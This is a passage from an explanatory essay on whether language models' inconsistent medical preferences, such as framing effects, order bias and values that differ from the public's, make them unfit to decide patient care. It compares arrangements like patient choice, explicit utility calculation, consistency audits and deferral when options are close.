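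An incoherent model can also be easy to predict. Someone who always ignores one-step differences in pain will make circular choices, but anyone who knows the rule can predict them. A model that always picks the first option is equally predictable. A hospital, however, needs to be able to predict the model's choices from the medical outcomes.

*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5 models told to answer as a patient, a physician or an operations manager. The models chose between ways of running an emergency department that differed in average waiting time and in the weekly opening hours of a unit for minor injuries. Their choices depended largely on which option came first. The researchers then predicted choices on new pairs with two statistical models, one using only the order of the options and the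 other also using waiting time and opening hours. The second predicted better in only two of the six combinations of language model and role.

That result is a serious problem for extrapolating from these models' choices. But it concerns hospital management. The researchers also ran the models on their own computers, so the strongest commercial systems may do better.

### Different advice for the same patient

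Suppose two patients have the same illness and the same values, but one asks a model about a treatment's chance of working and the other asks about its chance of failing. The model recommends the treatment to the first patient and advises the second against it. The argument from arbitrariness is that patients who are alike in every relevant way should get the same advice, and that the wording of their questions is not a relevant difference.

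Other irrelevant details can have similar effects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that when a model was choosing between two investments, adding a third that was plainly worse than one of them could change how strongly it preferred one of the original two. If the same happened in medicine, mentioning an obsolete drug could affect the choice between two modern ones.

One reply is that arbitrary advice does little harm when the options are almost equally good. In the same study, the models' rankings were fairly stable, and changes in the strength of preference showed only when the models were nearly indifferent. If two treatments are equally good for a patient, she loses nothing when the wording decides between them.

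But patients' wording is not random. If anxious patients more often mention the chance of failure, they will more often hear advice against treatment. The model's indifference also may not match the patient's. A model may value two treatments almost equally because it gives pain too little weight, while the patient has good reason to strongly prefer one. Advice that depends on wording could then lead her to choose the worse treatment for her.

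### Auditing a stated policy

Someone has to answer for the decisions a hospital delegates to a model. A regulator might approve a diagnostic model based on how many times worse it says a missed case is than a false alarm. But the experiments on stated ratios showed that a model's choices can imply a quite different ratio.

Suppose an auditor then finds that the model left a patient with a 10% risk untreated. That decision could be an error under the stated ratio but normal under the ratio its choices imply. The auditor can't tell from the statement whether the model malfunctioned or followed its usual policy, and the regulator has approved a policy that the model does not follow.

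If a model's choices imply a stable ratio, an auditor can estimate it and ask the regulator to approve that instead of the ratio the model states. This doesn't work if the ratio changes with the wording or the reasoning setting, because an audit of last month's decisions may then be a poor guide to next month's, when patients phrase their questions differently.

Accountability therefore doesn't require full coherence. A model that followed Buchak's rule, for example, would violate the independence axiom in a known and steady way, and an auditor could still check its decisions against that rule.

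### Compared with whom?

People are incoherent too, so a model's inconsistency is not by itself a reason to prefer a human. The model should be compared with whoever would otherwise decide, who may be a specialist with an hour to spare, a tired doctor with five minutes, a relative, or the patient alone. In the life-story experiment, GPT-5.4's answers were much less noisy than people's. In the test of medical dilemmas, physicians often disagreed with one another.

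Arkes and colleagues go further and argue that coherence is a poor general measure of good judgement. In their example, a person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, has coherent beliefs but is badly wrong. The researchers cite an estimate that a similar belief in the South African government led to some 330,000 deaths by delaying treatment. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it does not is incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but would support the right treatment.

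A survey of economists supports the same conclusion. In *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010) asked people at a 2006 economics conference about a screening test for prostate cancer. Those with logically inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average, while those with consistent beliefs were substantially less accurate. The published version (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) concludes that consistency may matter relatively little in important decisions that reward accuracy.

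These examples concern beliefs about facts, which researchers can check against the world. They can check a trade-off between pain and years of life only against the patient's own values. The argument still partly applies here, because an adviser who is slightly inconsistent but usually close to the patient's values is better than one who consistently applies the wrong ones. But when nobody has measured those values, consistency is one of the few things a hospital can test.

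Random errors matter less than systematic ones because averaging over repeated runs can remove them. Suppose a model gives a patient the right recommendation on 70% of independent runs. The majority of 11 runs will be right 92% of the time. If describing the treatment by its risks lowers the figure for a single run to 40%, the majority will be right only 25% of the time, so repetition makes the advice worse. Averaging reduces this kind of bias only if the runs also vary the wording and the order of the options.

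Even a model free of both problems may have values that many people reject. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) gave 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. Counting versions with and without reasoning separately, it tested 19 configurations.

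The models and people rated that patient almost equally responsible for the behaviour, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models tended to choose at random and wrote that deciding by behaviour would be unfair. Reasoning did not bring the models' allocations closer to people's. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable moral commitment, not a failure of reasoning.

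That position is coherent, since one can blame a person for smoking and still think that blame should not decide who gets a kidney. Some ethicists and patients would prefer the models' policy to the public's. But a model with either policy would pass a consistency test, so the test can't show which one a health service should adopt.

One model might also replace many people, so a bias in it would affect everyone they used to advise. Suppose 1,000 doctors each advise 100 patients, and each doctor has an independent 10% chance of giving too little weight to quality of life. About 10,000 patients will get skewed advice. If one model replaces all the doctors and has the same 10% chance of this bias, the expected number is still 10,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

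Concentrating decisions in one model also has advantages. A bias that affects 100,000 patients is easier to detect than one scattered among 100 doctors, and a developer may be able to correct it in one update. But the model is safer only if someone looks for the bias and can switch the system off.

### Ways of dividing the decision

Delegation is not all or nothing. A hospital could adopt any of these four arrangements, or combine them:

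| Arrangement | Main problem it addresses | Main problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model advises and the patient decides | Repeated switching without her consent | Advice that depends on wording |
| The patient states her values and a program calculates the best option | Circular choices and hidden priorities | Errors in her answers and in the medical probabilities |
| The model must pass a consistency audit | Unpredictable and arbitrary answers | Coherent but bad values |
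| The model defers when options are close | Unstable answers near indifference | Bias when the model is confident |

Leaving the decision to the patient is the simplest arrangement. She can refuse a third change of plan or reject advice that ignores what she cares about, but only if she notices the problem. If she sees only one answer, she can't know that a different phrasing of the question would have produced another. She may also follow the advice because she came for help with a choice she found too hard.

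In the second arrangement, the model's preferences are not used. Yu and colleagues recommend reviving the medical decision analysis principle of separating the probabilities of outcomes from the value a patient places on them. A model can help estimate the probabilities, the patient supplies the utilities, and an ordinary program calculates the expected utility of each option. Because every option gets one number, the program's recommendations cannot form a circle. An auditor can also check each step.

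Zilberstein and colleagues applied this approach to a policy for allocating donor hearts. They asked participants to compare outcomes for the whole system, such as survival after transplants and deaths on the waiting list, rather than choose between patients. Each answer rules out some possible weights for the policy's goals. For example, someone who prefers a 10-point gain on one goal to a 5-point gain on another must give the first goal at least half the weight of the second. Participants needed about 40 questions on average.

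The researchers also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, but none of the methods based on these models predicted choices more accurately than the simple weights. The current American policy achieved 66% of the best result possible with hindsight, as measured by the participants' combined utility function, and a policy designed to maximise that function achieved 95%. The second figure is high partly because the researchers used the same function to design and judge the policy. The experiment shows that explicit calculation is practical, but not that the participants' values were right. It also concerns a policy for many patients rather than treatment for one.

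Explicit calculation still depends on how well researchers can measure the patient's values. Yu and colleagues point out that questioning each patient takes time, that her answers can depend on how questions are framed, and that averages from population surveys may not fit her. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* concludes that no single utility function can faithfully summarise a language model's judgements of what a person wants. Having a model estimate the patient's utilities from her messages would therefore bring back the incoherence that the calculation was meant to avoid.

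A consistency audit tests a model before anyone relies on it. The audit by Boresta and colleagues also covered outpatient appointments. Models in the roles of intake staff, care provider and scheduler rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. Averaging the ratings preserved the differences between roles, but three rounds of discussion among the models could erase or reverse them. A hospital that used a panel of models to represent different interests might therefore lose those interests in the discussion.

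The researchers next checked whether uncertainty about the weights changed decisions. They compared the best decision under the average weights with one that guards against the worst case among plausible weights. The two methods gave different appointment schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons and different emergency department plans in five of six. An audit of medical advice could similarly report which recommendations would change across the range of weights consistent with a model's answers.

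Developers may be able to repair some of the faults an audit finds. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that further training set one open model's risk tolerance to chosen levels with high precision. The choices were about investments, so the method might not work for choices about years of life. Developers would also have to settle who chooses the target preferences. Even a model that passes every consistency test can apply the same bad trade-off to everyone, so an audit also has to compare the model's values with patients' values.

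Models have been found to be unstable mainly when options are close, so a program could defer in those cases. Suppose it returns the decision to the patient and her doctor whenever two options differ by less than 0.3 QALYs. In the opening example, if her utility after the operation would be 0.7, the operation leads by 0.78 QALYs and the program recommends it. If her utility would be 0.6, the operation trails by 0.36 QALYs and the program advises against it. At 0.65, the operation leads by only 0.21 QALYs, so the program defers. Deferral is also appropriate when she cannot rank the outcomes at all, but she would have to say so, because the program cannot infer this from the difference in QALYs.

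The size of the margin is a value judgement. A wider margin prevents more of the arbitrary answers, but it leaves more patients without the help they asked for, and deferral can be dangerous in an emergency. The margin must also use the patient's utilities. If the program relied on a model that overvalued survival, it might calculate a clear lead for the operation and recommend it to a patient for whom the choice was close or the operation was wrong.
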